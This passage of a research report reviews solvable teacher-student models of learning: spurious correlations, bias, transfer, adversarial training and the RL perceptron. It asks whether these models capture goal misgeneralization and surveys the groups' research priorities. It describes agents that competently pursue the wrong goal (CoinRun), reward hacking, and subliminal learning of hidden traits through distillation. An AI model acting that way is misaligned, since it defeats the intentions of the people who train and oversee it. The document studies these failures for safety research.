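c = y + noise of variance 1, and s = y + noise of variance 0.25.

The linear predictor with the smallest squared error is (c + 4s)/6, and the program uses its sign as the answer. The proxy gets four times the weight of the true cue because its noise has a quarter of the variance. For a boat, c + 4s has mean 5 and variance 1 + 16 × 0.25 = 5, so the answer is right 98.7 per cent of the time, compared with 84.1 per cent using the true cue alone.

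The link between blue backgrounds and boats is a spurious correlation, a relation that holds in the training data but is not part of the rule to be learned. Which of the two numbers is the true cue depends on what people want the program to recognise, not on anything in the numbers themselves.

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is later used on. If the new photographs show boats in dry docks and trucks by the sea, then s = −y + noise. For a boat, c + 4s then has mean −3, and the program is right 9.0 per cent of the time. Some shifts do little harm. If a worse camera raises the variance of the noise in c from 1 to 4 and the backgrounds don't change, the program is still right 96.1 per cent of the time.

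A model can be biased, in the sense of being systematically less accurate for one group than another, without any distribution shift. If the proxy is reversed for 10 per cent of the photographs, both in training and afterwards, the best linear predictor is proportional to 0.61c + 0.80s. It is right for 97.3 per cent of the majority and 39.7 per cent of the minority.

### What goal misgeneralization adds

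Lauro Langosco and colleagues defined goal misgeneralization for reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent takes actions and learns from rewards. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), they trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles.

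The position of the coin is a proxy, like the blue background. But the CoinRun result has three features that a wrong proxy alone does not provide:

- The agent acts, and each action changes the situation it faces next.
- It keeps its competence. An agent that fell into the first pit would also miss the coin, but nobody would say that it had a different goal.
- One can attribute a goal to it. "Reach the end of the level" predicts its behaviour across many levels. Langosco and colleagues made this condition precise by asking whether the behaviour is better explained by a goal or by a fixed mechanism that simply maps inputs to outputs.

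Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind stressed in *Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals* (2022) that goal misgeneralization can occur even when the training signal is correct. In CoinRun, for example, the agent was rewarded only for getting the coin. The paper also applies the term more widely, including to a language model.

Under the wider usage of "goal misgeneralization", the boat-and-truck program might be a borderline case. After the reversal it is wrong 91 per cent of the time, far more often than a program that had broken down and was guessing, because it still reliably follows the background. But the formula (c + 4s)/6 already predicts every answer, so attributing a goal to the program explains nothing further.

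### Two groups and one classifier

The most detailed solvable model of bias is in *Bias-inducing geometries* (Sarao Mannelli, Gerace and colleagues, 2022), by researchers in London, Trieste and Milan and at Google. Its motivating example is drug trials, in which women were long under-represented. The data consist of two overlapping clouds of points, one for each group, centred at v/√d and −v/√d. The clouds can differ in size and variance. Each group has its own perceptron teacher, and the two teachers can be anything from identical to unrelated. A single linear student learns from both groups. Replica calculations, checked against simulations, give its accuracy on each group in the high-dimensional limit.

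If the two groups have different teachers, no linear student can label everyone correctly, and the student mostly fits the larger group. Bias can remain even when both groups have the same teacher and one set of weights would be correct for everyone. This happens when one group is smaller and the labels are correlated with group membership, and scarce data make it worse.

Even when the groups are the same size, the student is more accurate on one of them if their variances differ. It needs fewer examples to learn a group with a small variance, and in some cases it does better on a group that supplies only 10 per cent of the data.

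In the model, training a separate student for each group usually makes things worse for the smaller group, because its student can no longer learn from the larger group's data. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues instead trained two students together, adding a penalty (γ/2)|w₊ − w₋|² that pulls their weights towards each other. They compared this with reweighting, the common method of giving some examples more weight in the loss. With reweighting, the best weights depended on the definition of fairness, and the setting that came closest to satisfying several definitions reduced accuracy for both groups. With coupled students, one value of γ was nearly best for all the definitions and also narrowed the gap in accuracy between the groups. Preliminary tests on CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities, gave similar results. The method requires at least rough knowledge of which group each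 example belongs to.

### Bias that changes sign during training

The replica calculation describes a student at the end of training. *Bias in Motion* (Jain, Nobahari, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues, 2024) uses the same kind of data to follow a linear student through online learning, and proves that its equations are exact in the high-dimensional limit.

In one case both groups have the same teacher and the same variance Δ, but the direction v between the clouds is slightly correlated with the label and acts as the proxy. Gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which the inputs vary most. The variance is |v|²/d + Δ along v and Δ in all other directions. In an example with |v|²/d = 16, Δ = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.5, the student learns the proxy after about 0.12 examples per dimension, but needs about 20 to learn the teacher's rule. In between, it classifies up to 90 per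 cent of inputs correctly by relying on the proxy. Later it stops relying on the proxy almost completely.

The favoured group can change during training too. When the two clouds have the same centre and their teachers differ slightly, the error at first falls faster for the group with the larger variance. In the long run, if the learning rate is small, the student favours the group with the larger product of data share and standard deviation. For example, if one group has 80 per cent of the data and variance 1, and the other has 20 per cent and variance 4, the student initially learns the smaller group about twice as fast but ends up favouring the larger one, because 0.8 × 1 exceeds 0.2 × 2. When the clouds also have different centres, the favoured group can change twice.

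Jain and colleagues found that bias could reverse once or twice during training in a two-layer network trained to detect rotated MNIST digits. In CIFAR10 photographs, the average brightness of a group served as its variance. Someone who measures bias at one moment in training can therefore get the sign of the final network's bias wrong. Some methods for removing bias use early mistakes to identify disadvantaged examples, and these reversals could cause them to identify the wrong ones.

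### A proxy that good tuning keeps

In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) found a different reason why students rely on proxies. They work in Austria, outside the five cities, but use closely related methods. In their model, each input has a core part and a correlated spurious part, and the label is a linear function of the core part plus noise. To measure reliance on the spurious part, they replace the core part with one from an unrelated example, as if pasting a truck in front of the boat's blue background, and calculate how strongly the student's output still varies with the original label.

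With enough data and no penalty on large weights, this reliance on the spurious part is zero on average, but a penalty introduces it. Suppose the core and spurious parts are single numbers with variance 1 and correlation 0.5, and data are unlimited. A penalty of λ = 0.5 reduces the weight on the core part from 1 to 0.625 and raises the weight on the spurious part from 0 to 0.125. Because the penalty discourages one large weight, the total loss is lower when the model recovers some of the lost signal through the correlated spurious part.

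Developers use such penalties because they usually reduce the error on new data from the same source. Bombari and Mondelli proved that the value of λ with the lowest error lies in a range where reliance on the spurious part is still increasing with λ. Tuning λ for ordinary test accuracy therefore leaves some reliance on the spurious part. They also showed that a network with fixed random features behaves like linear regression with an extra penalty that depends on the network's size. Experiments with coloured MNIST digits and CIFAR10 supported the theory.

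Longer training removes the proxy in the model of Jain and colleagues, and dropping the penalty does the same here. Neither would help in the boats and trucks example, where the true cue is noisy and the proxy therefore adds information about the training labels. Even with unlimited data, the proxy's weight would be four times that of the true cue.

### New tasks after the old one

Developers often respond to a shift by retraining. In transfer learning, they reuse the features of a network trained on a source task with plenty of data, and retrain only its last layer on a target task with little data. In *Probing transfer learning with a model of synthetic correlated datasets* (2021), Gerace, Saglietti and colleagues built the two tasks from a pair of hidden manifold models whose features and teachers can be made more or less similar. No theory predicts the features that the first network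 learns, so they trained it numerically and put its weights into a replica formula for retraining the last layer.

Transfer helped most when there were few target examples and the tasks were closely related. It improved test performance by up to 15 per cent over training from scratch when the tasks used two sets of handwritten letters that differed in a quarter of the letters. With many target examples, training from scratch was better. If the tasks were unrelated, the transferred features could do worse than random ones because they were specialised for the wrong task. Transfer from a complex task to a simple one produced roughly twice the gain of transfer in the opposite direction.

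In continual learning, the network must also remain able to do the old task. In *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021) trained a student with two hidden units on one teacher and then on another, with separate output weights for each. The student was large enough to learn both teachers, but training on the second overwrote some of what it had learned from the first. Forgetting was worst when the teachers were moderately similar, which matches earlier experiments with image recognition. Lee and colleagues suggest that a student can assign unrelated teachers to separate hidden units and doesn't need to separate identical ones, but has difficulty separating teachers that are moderately similar.

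Replay, a common remedy for forgetting, mixes old examples into the new training. In *Optimal Protocols for Continual Learning via Statistical Physics and Control Theory*, Mori, Sarao Mannelli and Mignacco (2024) calculated the best replay schedule. They could use control theory because a few overlaps describe the whole student. The best schedule begins with the new task alone and brings back the old one later. It beat strict alternation between the tasks, and a simplified version also worked on Fashion-MNIST. Under the best schedule, forgetting was lowest when the tasks were moderately similar, the opposite of what happens without replay. The damage that Lee and colleagues found therefore depends on the training schedule as well as on the tasks.

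In all these models the student receives correct labels for the new task. A CoinRun agent gets no such correction when the coin moves.

### Inputs chosen by an adversary

An adversary can produce a shift by making small changes to each input. In the boat-and-truck example, lowering the proxy s by 1 for every boat cuts the accuracy on boats from 98.7 to 67.3 per cent, while lowering c by 1 cuts it only to 96.3 per cent. Although the proxy is the more useful feature, it is also more dangerous if an adversary can tamper with it.

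Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues studied this conflict for linear students in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (2024), a paper from Krzakala's laboratory and Loureiro in Paris. They divided the input into blocks of features that differ in variance, importance to the teacher and exposure to attack. The student trains on the worst permitted version of each example, which for a linear student is equivalent to requiring a safety margin. They proved exact formulas for the ordinary error and for the additional error under attack, which comes from inputs that the student classifies correctly but the adversary can change enough to be misclassified.

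Defending some directions against attack lowers ordinary accuracy, as many experiments had suggested, but other directions can be defended without lowering it. Defending all features uniformly worked well. With only one type of feature, all forms of adversarial training perform equally well once data are plentiful, so simpler models could not have shown the difference. However, the adversary is outside the student, and the resulting mistakes follow the adversary's aim rather than one the student acquired in training.

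### The RL perceptron

The closest candidate for a solvable model of goal misgeneralization is a model of reinforcement learning from London and Trieste. Patel, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *The RL Perceptron*, with Sarao Mannelli, Goldt and Saxe, let a perceptron make a series of T choices between two actions, such as left and right. A teacher perceptron defines the right choice each time, but the student never sees it. It learns only at the end of the series, called an episode, whether it has earned a reward G. Its weights then change by

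Δw = (η/(T√d)) G Σ yₜxₜ,

where xₜ is what the student observes at step t and yₜ is its own choice. This is Hebb's rule with the student's choices in place of correct labels, and it resembles REINFORCE, a basic algorithm of reinforcement learning. Two overlaps describe the training, as in other online models.

If the reward requires all 12 choices in an episode to be right, an untrained student earns it in one episode out of 4,096 on average. Learning therefore begins with a long plateau, which a more lenient reward shortens. When 10 right choices out of 13 are enough, an untrained student succeeds in 4.6 per cent of episodes, compared with 0.01 per cent when all 13 must be right. But a rewarded episode can then contain up to three wrong choices, and the update reinforces those too, so the student ends up less accurate.

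Penalties for failure also speed up early training. But with long episodes and certain penalties, training has two stable end points, and a randomly initialized student almost always reaches the worse one.

Patel and colleagues tested the trade-off between learning speed and accuracy in a modified version of the video game Bossfight, in which an agent dodges projectiles. Agents trained with one life learned more slowly than agents with four, but eventually played better. In Pong, stricter conditions again slowed learning, but the runs were too short to show the final accuracy.

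A lenient reward is a simple case of an imperfect training signal, but in this model it does not produce a wrong goal. The student learns an inaccurate version of the right policy rather than a competent version of another one, because the observations have no preferred direction except the teacher's. The faulty part of the student's weights therefore points in a random direction, and separate runs would make unrelated mistakes. To solve the model, Patel and colleagues also had to assume that the student's choices do not affect what it observes next.

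The table applies the conditions from CoinRun to all the models.

| Model | What changes after training | Does the student act? | Competence after the change | Wrong goal one could attribute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sarao Mannelli and colleagues | Nothing | No | Not tested | None |
| Jain and colleagues | Nothing | No | Not tested | At most the proxy, early in training |
| Bombari and Mondelli | The core part no longer matches the spurious part | No | Partly lost | At most the proxy, in part |
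| Gerace and colleagues | The task, with new labels | No | Depends on similarity | None |
| Lee and colleagues; Mori and colleagues | The task, with new labels | No | Partly lost on the old task | None |
| Tanner and colleagues | Inputs, through an adversary | No | Lost near the boundary | None |
| Patel and colleagues | Nothing | Yes, but without affecting later observations | Not tested | None |

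None of these models meets all the conditions. The RL perceptron would come closer if its observations included a proxy that agreed with the teacher during training and reversed afterwards. The student would then consistently follow the proxy, but it would still be the boat-and-truck program, trained with rewards instead of labels. In CoinRun, the obstacles separate competence from the goal. To do the same in the RL perceptron, the student's actions would have to affect what happens next, which Patel and colleagues name as a possible extension.

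### Reward hacking and hidden traits

Research on two other failures of trained systems has grown quickly since 2025. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes reward hacking as behaviour that maximises a substitute for the intended objective while undermining the objective itself. The fault is in the reward, unlike in CoinRun, where the reward was correct. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) adapts a mathematical model from economics to AI systems. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom proved in 1991 that workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. The 2026 paper argues that reward hacking is similarly unavoidable when an evaluation covers fewer dimensions than the true objective. Unlike teacher-student models, its model describes incentives rather than how a student learns a rule from examples.

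The other failure, subliminal learning, occurs in knowledge distillation, where one network is trained on another's outputs. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) summarises the original experiment by Cloud and colleagues. They gave a language model a trait, such as a preference for cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer cats. The effect is most reliable when both models derive from the same original model.

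There are still competing explanations for the effect. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces it to a single direction in the teacher's internal activity. Removing that direction from the training data prevented the transfer. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports that others attribute the effect to links between particular numbers and the trait. The evidence comes mainly from experiments with language models, not from solvable models.

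The nearest work from the five cities is *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025), by Freya Behrens and Zdeborová in Lausanne. They trained teacher networks to memorise arbitrary labels, so there was no rule to discover. They then trained student networks on the teacher's probabilities for some of the examples and tested them on the rest. The students labelled the held-out examples correctly more often than chance.

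A perceptron with d weights shows how this is possible. It can memorise almost 2d random labels. If a student can work out the exact weighted sums for d of those inputs from the perceptron's output probabilities, it can solve d linear equations for the d weights and reproduce all the other labels. The result is relevant to subliminal learning because the student receives information that nobody would notice in the individual examples, although this information consists of memorised labels rather than a preference or a goal.

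Searches of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no solvable model from these groups in which a student competently pursues a wrong goal. The searches covered misalignment, reward hacking and hidden traits passed on by distillation, but they may have missed work, especially work that uses different terms. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), from November, also lists no model of misalignment in its overview of teacher-student research beyond ordinary supervised learning, which includes continual, curriculum, transfer and policy learning.

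## Which questions the researchers call central, and whether safety is among them

The physicists may lack a solvable model of goal misgeneralization because the problem is too hard for their methods or because they have been working on other questions. They state their priorities in reviews, essays and grant summaries.

### What eleven texts put first

Four of the texts are reviews or essays. *Machine learning and the physical sciences* (2019), by Carleo, Cirac, Zdeborová and colleagues, surveyed the exchange between the two fields. Zdeborová (2020), in *Understanding deep learning is also a job for physicists*, urged other physicists to join the search for a theory of neural networks instead of waiting for one. Gabrié and colleagues wrote their 2023 chapter for a book about replica symmetry breaking and its legacy. Cui (2024), in *High-dimensional learning of narrow neural networks*, turned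 part of a doctoral thesis from Zdeborová's laboratory into an introduction to the methods. Barbier and colleagues' 2025 theory of deep networks is a research paper, but it belongs here because it opens with three numbered questions.

Four of the six grant texts are on CORDIS. They are the 2016 summary of SMiLe, Zdeborová's first ERC project; the final report on SMiLe, for the period to February 2023; the summary of Barbier's project CHORAL; and *New theory describes deep neural network learning from high-order correlations*, about Goldt's project beyond2. The fifth text is a description of Zdeborová's second ERC project by NCCR MARVEL, a Swiss research network on materials, from when she won it in 2025. The sixth is Papageorgiou (2025), *EPFL joins global Simons quest to unlock the science behind AI*, an EPFL news item about a collaboration funded by the Simons Foundation.

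The table lists the texts by date. For the longer ones it covers the passages that state aims, such as introductions, outlooks and conclusions.

| Date | Text | Questions that come first | Emergence | Robustness | Safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | CORDIS, SMiLe summary | Why deep learning works; new training algorithms | Phase transitions, as a tool | No | No |
| 2019 | Carleo and colleagues | Why networks with more weights than examples generalize; which tasks are tractable; how to choose an architecture; how many examples a task needs | No | No | No |
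| 2020 | Zdeborová | Why large networks don't overfit; how many parameters they effectively have; why training avoids poor minima | No | One question about training and test data from different sources | No |
| 2021 call | CORDIS, CHORAL | How much data good representations need; how much more efficient algorithms need | No | No | No |
| 2023 | CORDIS, SMiLe final report | How performance depends on the network and the data | No | Passing hope | Passing hope |
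| 2023 | Gabrié and colleagues | Why training favours solutions that generalize; what depth adds | Open question, in the last sentence | No | No |
| 2024 | Cui | Why large networks don't overfit; why training avoids poor minima | Example | No | A reason for having a theory |
| 2024 call | CORDIS, beyond2 | How and what networks learn from correlations among three or more variables | No | No | Passing hope |
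| 2025 | NCCR MARVEL, Zdeborová's second project | How abilities emerge with scale; how little data and computation suffice; why certain designs work | Aim | Aim | No |
| 2025 | Papageorgiou, Simons collaboration | How AI systems learn, reason and create | Aim, in a broad sense | No | No |
| 2025 | Barbier and colleagues | How much data a given error requires; which features a network learns; whether practical algorithms reach the optimum | Phase transitions, as a result | No | No |

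Goal misgeneralization does not appear in any of these passages. The word "alignment" appears in the chapter by Gabrié and colleagues, but there it means how well the structure of the data matches the task.

The questions that come up most often date from 1995, when the American statistician Leo Breiman, after refereeing papers for a machine learning conference, asked why networks with so many parameters don't overfit, what their effective number of parameters is, and why training doesn't get stuck in poor local minima. Zdeborová quotes all three and Cui quotes two. Zdeborová (2019) also put them on a lecture slide, with the comment "Still not answered!"

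Breiman's questions are all about why a successful network works. In goal misgeneralization, a network also succeeds in training but later does something unintended. A complete answer to Breiman's questions might help with that problem, but a researcher who starts from them has no particular reason to model it.

The groups' work matched these statements of purpose fairly closely. In their outlook, Carleo and colleagues asked for models with realistic inputs, teachers whose labels depend on the structure of those inputs, an analysis of gradient descent, and a theory of networks with wide hidden layers. The hidden manifold model came out the same year and addressed the first two requests. A theory of stochastic gradient descent for a single unit followed in 2020, and Barbier's group solved a case with wide layers in 2025. So most of the lists probably omit safety because the groups were not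 working on it, and not only because of how scientists usually write.

### What "safe" means in the texts that mention it

Cui gives safety the most weight. Cui calls theory an "essential guard-rail for the safe development of the field" and argues that trial and error is no longer good enough once people use machine learning in sensitive areas such as health. Cui makes this argument in the first section, to explain why machine learning needs a theory. The closing section lists realistic data, wider networks and the dynamics of training as the open problems. None of these is specific to safety, but on Cui's view any progress in theory makes the technology safer to use.

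Goldt's summary of beyond2 on CORDIS ends with a similar thought. After two paragraphs on correlations in data, Goldt hopes in the last sentence that the results "might facilitate the safe deployment of neural networks in high-stakes applications".

In both cases "safe" is close to "reliable". The worry is that a network will make mistakes where they have serious consequences, for example in a hospital. AI safety researchers share this worry, but many are also concerned with goal misgeneralization. Lowering the generalization error does not address this if the new data come from the same source as the training data, because on such data the right and wrong goals may produce identical behaviour.

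Zdeborová came closer to the technical problem in 2020, though she did not use the word "safety". She listed questions that scientists ask when they apply machine learning, including how to quantify errors when training and test data may come from different sources. Such a difference is called distribution shift, and it is the condition under which goal misgeneralization becomes visible. She presented the question as a concern of users and did not include it in her own account of what a theory should explain.

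### How the wording of Zdeborová's grants changed

The 2016 summary of SMiLe and its final report, published on CORDIS, share several sentences almost word for word. Both describe deep learning as a largely empirical field without a theoretical understanding of its capacity and limitations. As examples of progress, the 2016 summary cites telling a dog from a cat and processing speech, and it describes the economic effects as a battle between internet giants and a wave of start-ups. The final report instead cites computers that answer complicated questions and write poems, and describes deep learning as having a profound effect on society. It also adds the hope that better theory could lead to "safer, more reliable and more performant systems".

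ChatGPT had appeared three months before the reporting period ended, which may explain both the poems and the new sentence. Researchers also have more reason to mention benefits to society in a final report than in a proposal, which specialists judge on scientific excellence. The hope had no visible effect on the research. The report lists 32 journal papers and 23 conference papers. Its summary of results covers learning curves, hard phases, the comparison with kernel methods, the role of extra weights, and gradient descent among spurious minima, but includes no result about safety.

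The project's original second objective also shifted. According to CORDIS, Zdeborová promised a new class of fast message-passing algorithms for deep learning in 2016. The team proposed such algorithms for training networks, but the project's main achievement was the theory, and Gabrié and colleagues wrote in 2023 that attempts to extend message passing to deep networks had been limited.

For the second grant, NCCR MARVEL gives the general aim as training networks with less energy, smaller datasets and greater robustness. The first specific question is how AI abilities emerge as networks grow, seen as a kind of phase transition. Emergence was not among the aims of the first grant, which included the word "safer". That word is missing from the 2025 text, but this is weak evidence of a change in aims because the text is a news item, not the proposal. Robustness could cover resistance to distribution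 shift or to adversaries, but the announcement does not define it and lists it beside savings in energy and data.

The Simons collaboration uses "emergence" more loosely. Zdeborová told Papageorgiou that understanding AI matters for making it more efficient and for discovering the laws behind "the very emergence of intelligence", meaning how intelligence arises at all, not the sudden jumps in test scores that Wei and colleagues described. The collaboration began in September 2025, lasts four years and has 17 principal investigators on three continents, including Zdeborová, Krzakala and Wyart.

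### The argument for solvable models

Zdeborová gives the fullest argument for the programme. A theory of deep learning has to deal with three things at once: the architecture of the network, the algorithm that trains it and the structure of the data. She gives a reason for each:

- The architecture must have several layers, because the evidence that such networks perform better is overwhelming.
- The algorithm matters because the existence of good weights is of no use unless a computer can find them in a reasonable time.
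- The data matter because training even a small network is computationally prohibitive for the worst possible data. Real data must therefore have some property that makes learning feasible.

The three ingredients also depend on each other. Engineers choose an architecture because it can represent the structure in their data in a way that their algorithm can learn, so a theorist who studies only one of the three may miss why it works. The physicists' results on extra hidden units in online learning support this. Zdeborová (2023) named the same three ingredients again in the abstract of a seminar talk.

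Zdeborová concludes that the field's classical models, which have unstructured inputs and at most two layers, do not provide a theory of deep learning, but that the same approach can provide one.

She defends simple models by comparing them to the Ising model of a magnet, which leaves out the quantum mechanics of magnetic forces and the details of real materials but still explains how a magnet loses its magnetisation as it warms up. In her view, a solvable model of a neural network should similarly keep only what is necessary to explain an observation. She sees a gap in machine learning between mathematicians who insist on full rigour and engineers who want a lower test error, and thinks physicists are used to working in between.

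Like Carleo and colleagues, she compares the state of deep learning to physics just before quantum mechanics, when existing theory could not explain experiments such as the photoelectric effect. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) compares deep learning to steam engines. People built steam engines before they understood them, and the attempt to understand them led to thermodynamics, which then explained far more than engines.

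The steam engine fits the physicists' results better in one respect, because thermodynamics limits the efficiency of any heat engine, just as the Bayes-optimal error is the lowest error any student can achieve. The comparison is less encouraging for safety. The great danger of steam engines was exploding boilers, and the limit on efficiency cannot be used to predict when a boiler will burst. Engineers reduced that danger mainly through stronger materials, safety valves and inspections.

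### Whether simple models are useful

In *Teacher-student models*, an undated abstract for a talk at the Flatiron Institute in New York, Krzakala asks "are these simplified models actually useful?" and promises only to attempt an answer.

Carleo and colleagues admit that the statistical physics of learning had rather little influence on practitioners or other theorists at its peak in the early 1990s. Simon and colleagues are optimistic about theory, but write that it still plays little part in the daily practice of deep learning. Theorists can often replace real data with artificial data that share certain statistics, and they have used this method to predict how well a small network removes noise from pictures of clothing. But according to Cui, they have no general way of knowing beforehand which statistics matter for a given network and task, so they usually learn whether a simplification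 was harmless by running the experiment whose result the theory was supposed to predict.

One reply is that solvable models are useful as benchmarks. An engineer who gets an error of 10 per cent on real data cannot tell whether a better method would get 9 per cent or 1. In a teacher-student model the best possible error is known, so researchers can measure how far standard methods fall short of it when data are scarce. Carleo and colleagues suggest this use, and Barbier also promises benchmarks for algorithms in the CHORAL proposal. But a method's ranking can change with the teacher, as it does for logistic regression.

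A better reply is to cite theory that changed practice. Gabrié and colleagues give several examples, including one about the random weights with which training starts. Suppose each layer of a network multiplies a small difference between two inputs by 0.9. After 50 layers, 0.5 per cent of the difference remains, and the network's outputs for the two inputs are nearly identical. If the factor is 1.1, the difference grows 117-fold and the output becomes chaotic. The gradients that train the early layers shrink or explode in the same way. Physicists calculated how the factor depends on the variance of the initial weights, and found that deeper networks can be trained when the factor is closer to 1. Researchers used a refined version of this idea to train networks of 10,000 layers without the usual normalisation tricks.

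The second example is the closest to the work in this field because it uses a perceptron and the replica method. In large networks the test error typically falls as a power of the amount of data, so each further improvement takes more data. In 2022 Ben Sorscher and colleagues calculated the error of a perceptron trained only on carefully selected examples. They found that the error can fall faster than any power law, almost exponentially, if one has a good measure of which examples to keep. They then tried the approach suggested by this solvable model on modern image-recognition networks, and beat the power law on real photographs, including ImageNet.

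Diffusion models are a third example. They learn to reverse a process that turns images into noise, an idea that came from non-equilibrium physics. Much of this work took place in the United States. Surya Ganguli of Stanford, who co-wrote the chapter and now directs the Simons collaboration, was involved in all three lines of research. The nearest equivalent from the five cities is Entropy-SGD, which produced smaller gains.

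Barbier and colleagues make a different case for relevance. The most efficient way to train a large language model is to increase the number of weights and the amount of text in equal proportion. Models trained this way therefore have roughly as many training examples as weights, the regime the 2025 theory covers. The researchers caution that language models are far more intricate, but hope that some insights remain qualitatively relevant.

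These replies rebut the claim that simple models can never inform practice, but they don't show that such models help with safety. The successful examples led to deeper networks, training that takes less compute, or better image generation, but none made a network's failures easier to predict.

### What a group of American theorists wants from theory

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* has 14 authors, all at American institutions, who share much of the Europeans' outlook. They list solvable models first among their five pieces of evidence that such a theory is emerging, and they too prefer accurate predictions of average behaviour to rigorous worst-case bounds. They propose to call the theory "learning mechanics".

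Simon and colleagues give safety as one of three reasons for having a theory, alongside scientific curiosity and practical benefit. They expect governments will need to regulate AI in some form, and argue that it is difficult to regulate something one cannot clearly describe. A theory could identify the variables and mechanisms that matter in a large model, which would help with reliability, oversight and control. One of their seven requirements for the theory is that it should be useful, and they count "rigorous foundations for AI safety work" among the uses.

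Simon and colleagues also want their community to work with researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computations the parts of a trained network perform. This branch of AI research is popular among people concerned with safety. They compare it to biology and their own subject to physics. A physicist might, for example, explain why training produces a mechanism that an interpretability researcher has found.

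The European texts contain no such proposal, although Barbier and colleagues do describe their second question as one of interpretability: which features can a network learn from a given amount of data? They answer it by measuring the overlap between the student's hidden units and the teacher's, which requires a teacher with known weights. Interpretability researchers usually study networks trained on text or images, for which nobody has a correct set of weights to compare against.

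The American paper asks for more than the Europeans do, but its preference for averages leaves a familiar problem unsolved. Suppose a theory correctly predicts that a system fails once in a million uses. If people use the system a billion times a day, it fails a thousand times a day, and the average does not show whether those failures are harmless or catastrophic. Someone who has to certify a system will therefore often want a bound that holds for every input in some class. Carleo and colleagues called the worst-case and solvable-model approaches complementary, and hoped the two would converge once theorists know when practical cases come close to the worst case. The question of when that happens is central to safety, but the later European texts do not address it.

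### Contact with safety organisations

The published record shows little direct contact between these researchers and the AI safety field. None of the five European reviews, essays and papers lists an author address at an organisation devoted to AI safety. Cui thanks a mathematics centre at Harvard and the Swiss National Science Foundation for support, and the ERC paid for most of the work by Barbier and colleagues. When Zdeborová listed the places where physicists and machine learning researchers had recently met, she named programmes at two Californian institutes for physics and mathematics and workshops at the main machine learning conferences. Informal contact, such as private advice or unrecorded talks, would not appear in these sources.

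The clearest exception is still Sarao Mannelli's grant from the UK AI Security Institute. There is also an indirect connection to AI safety through the Simons Foundation in New York. The foundation funds the collaboration that includes the three Lausanne professors, and it runs the Flatiron Institute, where Krzakala asked whether teacher-student models are useful. Three of the 14 authors who want theory to serve AI safety work there.

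## What spin-glass physicists have said about AI since the Nobel Prizes of 2021 and 2024

These physicists have talked about AI in interviews, lectures and petitions as well as in their papers and grant proposals. The Nobel Prizes of 2021 and 2024 gave some of them a much larger audience, and since 2025 Giorgio Parisi has used his audience to campaign for public AI research in Europe.

### What the prizes were for

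Parisi received half of the 2021 physics prize, and Syukuro Manabe and Klaus Hasselmann shared the other half for modelling the Earth's climate. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cited Parisi's discovery of how disorder and fluctuations interact in physical systems, from atoms to planets (*The Nobel Prize in Physics 2021*, 2021). The citation does not mention AI, but *Giorgio Parisi*, a short account of his work on the Nobel Prize website, lists machine learning after mathematics, biology and neuroscience among the fields outside physics that his discoveries help to explain.

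The 2024 prize went to John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist in Toronto, "for foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks". In *They trained artificial neural networks using physics* (2024), the Academy credited Hopfield with an associative memory and Hinton with a method that finds properties in data by itself. Hinton's method, the Boltzmann machine, dates from the 1980s and adds hidden units and thermal noise to Hopfield's network.

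### Whether the 2024 prize was for physics

Some physicists objected within minutes of the announcement. Jonathan Pritchard, an astrophysicist in London, wrote that it was "hard to see that this is a physics discovery", according to Scientific American's *AI Comes to the Nobels*. Sabine Hossenfelder, a physicist in Munich, said the work was computer science and regretted that physics had lost its one day a year in the spotlight. Matt Strassler of Harvard replied that the research belonged to all the fields it had drawn on. Physics World's *AI enters the fold with the 2024 Nobel Prize for Physics* joked that if the two laureates had won the medicine prize instead, physicists would have complained about being overlooked.

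Marc Mézard defended the prize in *Nobel Prize 2024* (Europhysics News, 2024) by tracing a short history from magnets and spin glasses to Hopfield's network, and then to Hinton's networks that learn categories.

This history shows that Hopfield's network came from physics, but it is weaker evidence that today's AI did. Mézard himself writes that Boltzmann machines were too slow for wide use, and that feedforward networks, which pass signals in one direction from input to output, developed in parallel. Researchers did use a simplified Boltzmann machine to prepare some feedforward networks for training, but for the recent breakthroughs Mézard claims only "deep conceptual links" to the physics of the 1980s. The science writer Anil Ananthaswamy similarly acknowledged in Scientific American that the connection with physics became more tenuous as feedforward methods took over.

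Lenka Zdeborová answered differently: "We need the way of thinking we have in physics to study machine learning." Her claim is about how to explain neural networks now, and it could be true even if the prize-winning work was computer science. Parisi argued that physics keeps expanding and that the Nobel Prize should include the new areas. On that view, the critics were using an outdated definition of physics. Searches found no public comment on the prize by Florent Krzakala.

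### Hopfield's and Hinton's warnings

Simona Cocco and Rémi Monasson, two physicists writing in École normale supérieure's *Prix Nobel de physique 2024*, noted that both winners of the prize, Hopfield and Hinton, had already drawn attention to AI's potential dangers and to the need to understand them better. Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI's commercial use.

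Hopfield and Hinton worry mainly about loss of control, meaning that people might become unable to correct or stop a very capable system. In March 2023 Hopfield signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American charity, asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May 2023 Hinton signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco that placed the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. After the 2024 Nobel Prize was announced, Hopfield told reporters that, as a physicist, he was unnerved by a technology he did not understand well enough to know its limits.

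### A manifesto for a European centre

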